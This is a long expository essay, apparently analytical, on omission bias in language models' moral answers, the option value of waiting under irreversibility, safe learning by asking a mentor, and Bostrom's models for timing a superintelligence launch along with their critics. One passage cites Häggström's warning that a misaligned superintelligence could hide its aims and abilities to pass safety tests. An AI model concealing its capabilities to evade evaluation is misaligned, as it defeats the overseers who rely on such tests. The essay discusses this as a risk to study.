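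Random answering would produce the same outcome in half of the pairs, and two of these models did worse than that. In each family with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, since the models may also differ in their training.

The rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the scenarios. On average, the models chose inaction twice in 30% of the pairs the researchers selected, but in only about 12% of a sample of the pairs they had rejected. So the rates in the table describe hard cases and don't measure how often the models would give biased advice in general.

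Not every model preferred inaction. Gemini-2.0-Flash acted in both versions of a pair more than three times as often as it held back in both. Lee and colleagues tested five other models, which chose inaction in both versions in 6.0% to 25.2% of pairs. Two of these, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, acted in both versions more often than they held back in both.

Answering no to both versions of a question is not always a mistake. The committee described earlier counted harm from its own acts double and thought a treatment was 40% likely to be safe. It would have refused to approve the treatment, but would not have banned it if it were already on sale. Under OMIT, that committee would be classed as biased, although it was applying its principle consistently. The two versions may also differ in ways that matter. For example, the friend who is about to kill the deer has already made a decision, and stopping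 them means overruling it. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't imply that acting or holding back is morally better.

A more serious problem with applying the results to omission bias is that holding back is the "no" answer in every OMIT scenario. A model that tended to answer "no" whatever "no" meant would get the same score as one that favoured inaction. Cheung and colleagues found this tendency, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models lean towards "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can shift models' moral judgements.

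### Trying to remove the bias with instructions

Lee and colleagues also tested whether different instructions would make the eight models more consistent. The table gives the average results.

| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
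| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning more than halved the rate of inaction in both versions. In one scenario, a colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When Llama-3.1-70B answered directly, it chose not to report the colleague, but it also chose not to stop a report that was about to be submitted. When it was told to think step by step, its reasoning included how much the patients needed the medicine, and it chose both not to report the colleague and to stop the report.

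But only about half of the improvement was a gain in consistency. Inaction in both versions fell by 16 percentage points, while action in both versions rose by about 8. Asking for a principle first had a similarly mixed result. For Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced omission bias from 11.0% to 1.4% but raised action bias from 4.6% to 19.4%, so the model became less consistent overall.

Telling a model to imagine the default reversed nearly doubled its omission bias, even though the instruction resembles the reversal test that Bostrom and Ord proposed for people. Lee and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps explains this. This instruction and the one to argue for the opposite both ask for an answer first, and the model may then use its reasoning to defend that answer. Having the model state a principle before it answers avoids this problem.

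The explanation fits the averages but not every model. Asking Llama-3.1-8B for a principle raised its omission bias from 49.1% to 89.6%, and asking it to imagine the default reversed raised it to 96.3%. Both instructions required the same unusually worded answer line at the end, which may have confused such a small model. When Llama-3.1-8B is excluded, asking for a principle works about as well as thinking step by step. The remaining models chose inaction in both versions an average of 11% of the time with either method.

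### Newer models

Six of the eight models in the main test date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not apply to the models people now use. Of the five additional models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction in both versions 17.9% of the time and Grok 4.3 did so 11.9% of the time. Both models therefore show the pattern, though at rates well below the highest in the main test.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on twenty moral dilemmas. His results help explain why omission bias is hard to measure, although he did not measure it himself. When a model answers no, the answer may reflect a bias toward the word "no", toward that option's position, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these effects by asking whether the model approved or opposed an action, changing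 the order of the options, and replacing yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B. He measured each on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last, but no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed. The OMIT results include the same model, and "no" always means inaction there. At least some of its 17.9% could therefore come from a preference for the word "no" rather than for inaction, although the two studies may not have run the model in the same way.

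Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, looked almost unbiased in an ordinary yes-or-no test, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In OMIT, a model like this might agree to have the friend kill the deer and also agree to stop the friend. Those answers would count as action bias even if the model had no preference for acting.

Newer models were not reliably better. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias, although every effect was small for Opus 5 with maximum reasoning. Huang avoided the problem by letting the models state their decisions in their own words and having a separate model classify each one. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. Using the same method with OMIT's scenarios would show how often a model really prefers not to help the deer, and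 how often its answer just reflects a tendency to say no.

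## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and the value of waiting

People sometimes hold back because they expect to know more later and can't undo what they do now. The treatment table leaves out this reason for waiting, since the committee has only one chance to decide. Suppose instead that the committee can wait a year for laboratory work that will show for certain whether the treatment is safe.

Suppose the chance of harm is 40%. Approving now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36. If the committee waits, it will approve the treatment only if it is safe, but patients will go without it for a year. If the delay reduces the benefit from 100 units to 80, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48.

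| | Treatment is safe | Treatment is harmful | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | +100 | −60 | 36 | 60 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +80 | 0 | 48 | 20 |
| Withhold for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Waiting is better than approving now by 12 units on average. It avoids a 40% chance of losing 60 units, which raises the expected value by 24, but gives up 20 units with a probability of 60%, which lowers it by 12. The whole gain comes from avoiding the loss. If the committee learned nothing during the year, approving after the delay would be worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 60 = 24 units, and the committee would have done better to approve at once.

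Waiting is also worse than approving now if the delay reduces the benefit too much. If the benefit falls from 100 to 100 − *k*, the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × (100 − *k*), which drops below the 36 expected from approving now once *k* exceeds 40. A committee that follows minimax regret would accept a larger reduction. Its largest possible regret is *k* if it waits and 60 if it approves now, so it would wait unless *k* exceeded 60.

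### Arrow, Fisher and Henry

Economists call this gain the option value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed it for decisions about developing natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result that year. In Arrow and Fisher's model, a planner can develop the land now or later but can never restore it, and will learn in the meantime how valuable development is. A planner who uses today's averages and ignores the information to come will understate the case for preserving the land.

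Arrow and Fisher corrected this error by subtracting an amount, the quasi-option value, from the value of developing immediately. It equals the value of waiting if one expects to learn, minus its value if one doesn't. For the committee this is 48 − 24 = 24, the same as the expected loss avoided.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) reply to a critic who had confused the tax with the overall advantage of waiting. A positive quasi-option value doesn't show that waiting is right. If the delay cost 50 units instead of 20, the quasi-option value would still be 24, but waiting would be worth only 30 and the committee should approve now. Arrow and Fisher had also written that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. On their account, irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which are then compared with the costs as usual.

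Henry's irreversibility effect says that someone who expects more information before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested whether people behave this way when making portfolio and investment choices, and they report strong support. This matters for the dispute over omission bias because someone who holds back may do so because they expect to learn more, rather than because they dislike acting.

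The effect holds most reliably for all-or-nothing decisions like the committee's. It can fail when people choose how much to do and the benefits don't rise in proportion.

### The bad news principle

The economist Ben Bernanke used the same idea to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a simple rule for a project that a firm can start now or later but cannot undo. The firm should start now only if

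cost of delay > probability that starting now will prove a mistake × size of that mistake.

The committee should wait, because its expected cost of delay is 12, which is less than the 24 on the right-hand side. The rule doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since even a firm that likes risk has a reason to wait for information that might save it from a bad project.

The rule doesn't include good news. Bernanke called this the bad news principle in the version he published in 1983. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, restates it as the principle that, given the current return, willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. Someone who waits can still go ahead when good news arrives, so they collect the later gains either way. Acting now and waiting differ in what happens in the meantime and what happens if the news is bad.

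Suppose a safe treatment would be worth 1,000 units instead of 100, and a year's delay would still reduce that by 20. Approving now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 24 = 576 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 980 = 588, so waiting is still better by 12. Now suppose a minor treatment has a 90% chance of gaining 10 units and a 10% chance of losing 60, and delay would reduce the gain by 8. Approving it now is worth only 3, but the committee should still do so, because the expected loss from delay is 7.2 and the expected loss avoided by waiting is 6. Bernanke likewise concludes that a project's expected value is a poor guide to when to start it, since a firm may be right to defer a very valuable project and start a barely worthwhile one.

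The example with 1,000 units depends heavily on assuming that delay still loses 20 units. If each year's delay instead loses a fifth of the benefit, the committee would lose 200 units by waiting when the treatment is safe. The expected loss from delay is then 120, far more than 24, and the committee should approve. The size of the good news now matters because it determines how much is lost by waiting. Medical benefits often work like this, since patients lose more while waiting for a better treatment.

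Waiting can also be valuable when the committee would otherwise refuse the treatment. With a 70% chance of harm, approving now has an expected value of −12, so a committee that had to decide today would refuse. Waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × 80 = 24, all of it from the 30% chance that the treatment turns out to be safe.

When each person reasonably waits, the result can be a slump. Bernanke imagines that energy-exporting countries unexpectedly form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but can't convert one kind into the other. Investment may collapse until they know more, even though in every period investing in some machine seems better than leaving resources idle.

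### When holding back is the permanent mistake

Irreversibility does not always favour inaction, because patients may die of their illness while the committee waits. The 20 units lost by waiting may include such deaths. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear.

Some acts are also easier to undo than they look. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade on their own and how far people could reverse them. Suppose the committee could approve the treatment now, still learn within the year whether it is harmful, and withdraw it if so. If withdrawal limits the loss to 30, approving now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48, the same as waiting. If the loss would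 be smaller, the committee should approve now and be ready to withdraw the treatment.

A postponed opportunity may not come back, as the same post points out. A treatment for an outbreak is useless once the outbreak has passed, and a company may abandon a drug while waiting for approval. If there is a 25% chance that the opportunity disappears during the year, waiting is worth 0.75 × 48 = 36, the same as approving now. If the chance is higher, waiting is worse.

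In other cases, acting keeps the options open, so option value supports intervention over omission. A government that limits factory pollution in a lake can relax the limits if the lake turns out to matter little. If it does nothing and the lake's plants and fish die out, no later limit will restore them.

### Knowledge that comes only from acting

So far the committee has been able to learn while it waits, because the laboratory work continues without it. Charlier points out in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the irreversibility effect is traditionally presented on the assumption that more information arrives whatever the decision maker does. If people can learn about an option only by choosing it, waiting is worth much less.

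Fisher and Hanemann distinguish dependent learning, which requires some development, from independent learning, which does not. Finding out whether there is oil under the sea off California is dependent learning, because somebody has to drill exploratory wells. Biologists can study whether wild plants have medicinal uses without anyone clearing the land, so that is independent learning. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common in environmental decisions, where the main doubt usually concerns what development would destroy. They accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, though how much it does so depends on how quickly a small amount of development produces the information.

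New treatments often involve dependent learning, since laboratory work can't fully show what a drug does in people. Suppose the committee can learn whether the treatment is safe only by giving it to a share *f* of patients for a year. If it is safe, these patients gain 100 each and the rest gain 80 a year later. If it is harmful, only the share *f* suffers the loss of 60. The expected value is

0.6 × [100*f* + 80(1 − *f*)] − 0.4 × 60*f* = 48 − 12*f*.

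A trial with a tenth of the patients is worth 46.8, almost as much as learning the answer without treating anyone. The committee should make the trial as small as it can while still getting a reliable answer. Even if it had to treat everybody to get the answer, the value would be 36, more than the 24 from waiting a year and learning nothing. A committee that refuses a trial out of caution may therefore be choosing not to learn the answer.

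Whether to wait depends on which mistake would be permanent, what can be learned by waiting, and what harm the delay could do. A patient with a slow-growing tumour has a good reason to wait, because surgery can't be undone and a scan in six months may show, at little risk, whether she needs it. If the tumour is growing fast, she could lose the chance of a cure in those six months. The answer differs even though surgery is the act and waiting is the omission in both cases.

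### Learning when one error is final

Researchers who design learning algorithms face the same problem over a long series of decisions. They add up a program's formal regret over all its rounds, usually by comparing it with the best policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation). They consider the program successful if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total equals the square root of the number of rounds, it is 100 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.01 per round.

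Most programs with such guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour and see what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this is safe only if the program can recover from its mistakes. In some standard models, actions have no lasting effect. In others, the program can always get back to where it was, or someone resets it at the start of each attempt.

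Without such an assumption, exploring can be ruinous. For example, one untried action might lead to a reward of 1 in every later round and another to a reward of 0 forever, with no way for the program to tell them apart. If it picks one at random, its expected average regret is one half, and further experience cannot reduce it.

A program with a low average regret can also pass the usual test despite having made a fatal error. If a regret of 0.01 in a round means a 1% chance of such an error, a program that averages 0.01 over 10,000 rounds has almost certainly made one.

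Plaut and colleagues therefore change both the goal and the way the program learns. In each round, it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI doctor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through every round safely. The program's regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus its own:

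regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the program's payoffs).

As the number of rounds grows, the total of this regret over the whole run should approach zero, not just the average per round. The share of rounds in which the program asks for help should also approach zero, so that the program becomes self-sufficient.

The program never sees the payoffs, because in real life one can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It has only the mentor's advice, and needs some way to apply that advice to other situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore make an assumption they call local generalisation. If the program copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action in the present situation by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a fixed number.

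### Why asking is not always enough

The first result is negative. If the program asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. In that case, the program is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof places the situations along a line and divides it into many short sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the program asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it never asks, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. With *L* equal to 1, each wrong guess adds on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. After some 450,000 wrong guesses, the program's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1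 in 77,000.

The proof works only if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result instead assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a program could learn by standard methods if catastrophe were impossible. Plaut and colleagues show that a fairly simple algorithm then meets both goals.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, which it lowers when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It usually follows a policy chosen according to these weights. It asks the mentor for help occasionally at random, and also whenever the current situation is too different from all those in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm each mistake does.

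The guarantee is much stronger in principle than in practice. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the limit on regret after *T* rounds shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1). Halving the limit takes eight times as many rounds when *n* is 1, and about two million times as many when *n* is 10. A realistic description of a patient would need more than ten numbers. These are worst-case limits, so a program might do far better, but the theorem is not evidence that a particular AI doctor will soon be safe on its own.

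Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to programs that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in a world where some changes are permanent. They also criticise guarantees that judge a program only by what it could still achieve after its past errors. By that standard, a program that has ruined everything has no further regret, because nothing it does can matter. Their measure compares the program with a mentor who started from the same place, so an early ruinous choice counts against it in every later round. Under similar assumptions, they prove that average regret and the share of rounds in which the program asks for help can both approach zero.

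The mentor lets the program learn without making the fatal error itself, much as the laboratory work let the committee learn. But this works only if the mentor acts safely. The 2024 paper suggests that if no available mentor acts safely almost all the time, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. An experienced surgeon can supervise an AI surgeon because people have performed the operation many times, but nobody has such experience with a drug that no patient has taken, or with an AI far more capable than any person.

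## Launching or delaying superintelligence: the calculations and their critics

Some people conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, because a fatal mistake in launching one would be permanent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out what people would lose by not building one. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could find cures for disease and ageing.

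Bostrom compares humanity, as it decides whether to develop superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and these risks add up. Surgery carries a large immediate risk but may give the patient many more years. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

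The calculations count only people alive now, and measure how well they fare by the length and quality of their lives. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective. He leaves future generations for later work, and says his results don't by themselves support any policy.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, since life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is just over 30. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. This gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. When the probability of failure is *x*, launching now gives people more years on average than never launching if

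(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97.1%.

The general formula also allows for differences in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people live 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33.3%, or to 66.7% if all 60 years are twice as good.

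These figures show how much risk would be worth taking for a benefit of a given size, not how large the risk is. The 97% figure depends on a benefit that nobody has shown to be achievable. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. The version posted for online discussion has the more cautious "becomes plausible".

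### The choice as a regret table

Bostrom compares averages and doesn't calculate regret, but his figures are enough to fill in a regret table like the committee's, with results measured in years of life per person.

| | Launch would succeed | Launch would kill everyone | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 (regret 0) | 0 (regret 40) | 40 |
| Never launch | 40 (regret 1,360) | 40 (regret 0) | 1,360 |

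Under maximin, nobody should launch, because people now alive could be left with 0 years of life if superintelligence is launched, but would have at least 40 if it is not. Minimax regret favours launching by a wide margin, because they could lose at most those 40 years by launching but could miss out on 1,360 by refusing.

Following minimax regret here would be more reckless than following Bostrom's own calculation. If the risk of failure were 99%, launching would give people only 14 years of life on average, and under his formula it would be the wrong choice. Under minimax regret it would still be the right one, because the rule doesn't take probabilities into account.

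### How long to wait

If safety research lowers the risk over time, people can also launch later. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a fixed share each year. It starts at *p*₀ and after *t* years has fallen to *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*), where *r* measures the speed of progress. The average number of years that people now alive can expect is then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

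The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Bostrom solves for the best launch date, and his solution amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is below 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would add about 27 years to the average life by reducing the risk, and people would also live through the year itself. But 2.5% of them would die during that year, before the launch, which would take about 28 years off the average. Waiting any longer would therefore shorten the average life.

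These are some of the delays he calculates:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
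| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays come from high risks that research reduces slowly but steadily, because rapid progress makes a long delay unnecessary and very slow progress usually makes it pointless. Bostrom's full table lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but this seems to be an error, since his formula gives about 31.

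Some readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary. The figure affects the 97% threshold much more than it affects the timing. With a life expectancy of a million years after launch and progress of 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches 19.2% instead of 18.6%.

### Discounting and risk aversion

People may care less about years in the distant future. If they discount each year by 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in today's terms, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

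Discounting has the opposite effect if life after a launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But even an unlimited improvement doesn't justify launching however high the risk. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait while the risk is above about 34%, because waiting makes them more likely to get that better life.

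Bostrom allows for risk aversion by supposing that each extra year adds less value the longer someone lives. The value of *y* discounted, quality-adjusted years is proportional to *y*^(1 − γ), where a higher γ means more caution. He uses a γ of 0.26, taken from health economics, and assumes that life after launch is twice as good. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this caution lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to 8.4, by which time the risk is about 21%.

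A γ of 0.26 represents fairly mild risk aversion. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Someone with this γ would also refuse, but would accept a 30% chance of immediate death for a 70% chance of doubling the value of their remaining life. Anyone who would refuse that gamble too has a γ of about 0.49 or more, and the highest Bostrom tries is 0.35. His claim that risk aversion doesn't radically change the results therefore holds only for a limited range of attitudes to risk.

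### A short pause before deployment

In the calculations so far, the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to fall faster once developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and can test it directly. He therefore separates the time needed to build the system from any pause before deploying it widely.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk from launching it falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on. The best pause after building the system is about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk. The longer pause ends when the yearly fall in risk slows from 25% to 5%.

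If developers can also speed up the first stage, they should often do so. In the same scenario with a 50% risk, the best plan is to build AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years, which leads to a launch 3.7 years earlier than building it at the default pace without a pause. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on a burst of safety progress at the end, and the rates are assumed rather than measured. If researchers learned just as much from weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry to the final stage. The plan also requires developers to stop when they have a finished product and the strongest incentive to sell it.

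### Tests that may change the date

Developers may also learn how dangerous a system is by waiting, which gives waiting the option value discussed earlier. In Bostrom's testing model, they start out believing that the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time. After each result, developers update their beliefs and decide whether to launch or keep waiting.

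The average risk starts at 50%, and safety work lowers it to 40% by the first test. The developers should then lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes, or raise it to about 64% if the system fails. Neither result is conclusive, but a series of tests can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one.

In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. Testing is worthwhile in both because it lets developers launch safer systems early and hold dangerous ones back.

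The model assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one with aims that conflict with people's, might hide its aims and abilities. Such a system could pass every test, and its developers would become more confident each time. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

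### Whose lives count

Suppose the risk is now 50% and falls by 5% a year. Bostrom's basic formula, without discounting, gives these results:

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Average years for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 |
| In 9 years | 32% | 774 |
| In 22 years | 16% | 694 |
| In 45 years | 5% | 459 |

For people now alive, the best time to launch superintelligence is in about nine years, when the risk of extinction is still nearly one in three. Waiting 45 years would cut that risk to 5%, but about two thirds of the people now alive would die before the launch. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would wait much longer.

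Even partial concern for future generations can change the answer. One reader re-ran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who comes later. In this example, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine and halve the risk. They would live an average of 694 years, compared with 700 if they launched at once.

Counting future people can also reverse the result of the regret table. Suppose humanity would last another *F* years at its present size if nobody launched, and that a successful launch wouldn't change this. The regret from a fatal launch is then 40 + *F* years per person now alive, while the regret from never launching is still at most 1,360. Minimax regret therefore favours never launching once *F* exceeds 1,320. But if a successful launch would also make humanity last much longer, perhaps by protecting it from other disasters, never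 launching could again have the larger regret.

That is a reason to launch eventually, but not necessarily to hurry. As Bostrom now summarises it, his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that, from an impersonal perspective, even a very long delay in developing technology can be best if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, a one-year delay would use up a billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. The reduction would therefore justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

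Other existential risks shorten the delay, because humanity could be destroyed while it waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs these against the risk of launching. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that something else destroys humanity, and research cuts the risk from superintelligence by 10% a year. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should launch when the risk from superintelligence falls to about 0.9%. Starting from 20%, this takes 29 years, compared with eight months on Bostrom's person-affecting calculation.

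Both calculations weigh progress in safety against the danger of waiting. They differ because everyone now alive is likely to die within decades, whereas humanity may not. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worries that selfish actors would accept a higher risk.

Several readers objected to counting only people alive now. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one compared this assumption to the standard of a person willing to kill others to avoid dying. The reader also thought it decided the answer in advance, and argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked everything for very small chances of immortality, and humanity might be extinct.

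Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that it's useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Another reader cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

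One defender of the paper goes further than Bostrom, arguing that people should usually do what helps the billions who are alive now or will soon exist. This reader would not treat them as negligible because of speculation about what might happen in millions of years. This is a serious objection to *Astronomical Waste*, in which a large enough future can outweigh everyone alive. It is less effective against a modest concern for the future, since people can care more about the living and still care whether anyone comes after them.

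### Getting richer at the risk of extinction

According to Bostrom's summary of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Chad Jones considers the related question of how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

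As a simplified example, suppose the AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, where a 1% rise in income adds about 0.01 units. Another year of AI then adds about 0.1 units to every later year, while the risk of extinction lowers the expected value of each of those years by 0.06 units. The gain is larger, so the planner should start the AI.

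With logarithmic utility, each 10% rise in income adds about 0.1 units of utility, however rich people already are. But as life gets better, people have more to lose from extinction. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth 10 units, because the expected loss from a 1% annual risk of extinction is then 0.1 units, which equals the gain from growth. This happens after 40 years of growth, by which time the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%.

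If utility is more curved, so that doubling people's income halves the value of a further 10% rise, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, when the total risk has reached about 4%. Incomes still grow at the same speed, but the growth soon stops being worth the risk. Two planners who agree on every probability and count the same lives can accept very different risks if they disagree about how much it matters that rich people become richer.

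Jones also finds that the planner can accept much more risk if AI reduces mortality. His earlier work with Robert Hall helps explain this. As people get richer, extra consumption quickly loses value, but extra years of life remain valuable. Bostrom's model concerns longer lives, so the falling value of extra consumption, which makes Jones's planner stop early, matters less there.

Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model by letting the economy grow without AI and a pause or safety spending reduce the risk. Both changes should make pausing more attractive, since people could become richer without AI and use it more safely later.

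### If people could live longer anyway

Bostrom's basic model assumes that people will keep dying at today's rate until a launch. Critics reply that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. One objects that Bostrom considers this only as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. Others say that he overlooks cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and the benefits people could get from less powerful or less autonomous AI systems.

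The objection could change the best time to launch far more than the case for launching at all. If people could expect another 200 years of life without superintelligence, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall only from 97% to 86%. But with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay would rise from eight months to more than 15 years, because far fewer people would die during the wait.

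Bostrom accepts that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk might be minimal. But in the discussion he noted that few people choose cryonics and that progress against ageing has been slow. He also argues that mortality could rise instead, for example if AI systems short of AGI help people make biological weapons. This part of the dispute is mostly about probabilities, and better evidence on ageing research could narrow it.

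Another objection is that failure could be worse than the death of everyone, which Bostrom treats as the worst result. Some readers feared that a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep others in permanent misery. If every failure led to such a life, and it were as bad as a 1,400-year life after a successful launch would be good, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 49%. A smaller chance of this result would lower the threshold less. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could accept a higher probability of misalignment than of extinction.

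### Who may take the risk

Haggstrom mainly objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which Haggstrom thinks might be too much to ask, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also doubts the model's assumptions about what people want. He expects the average person to refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

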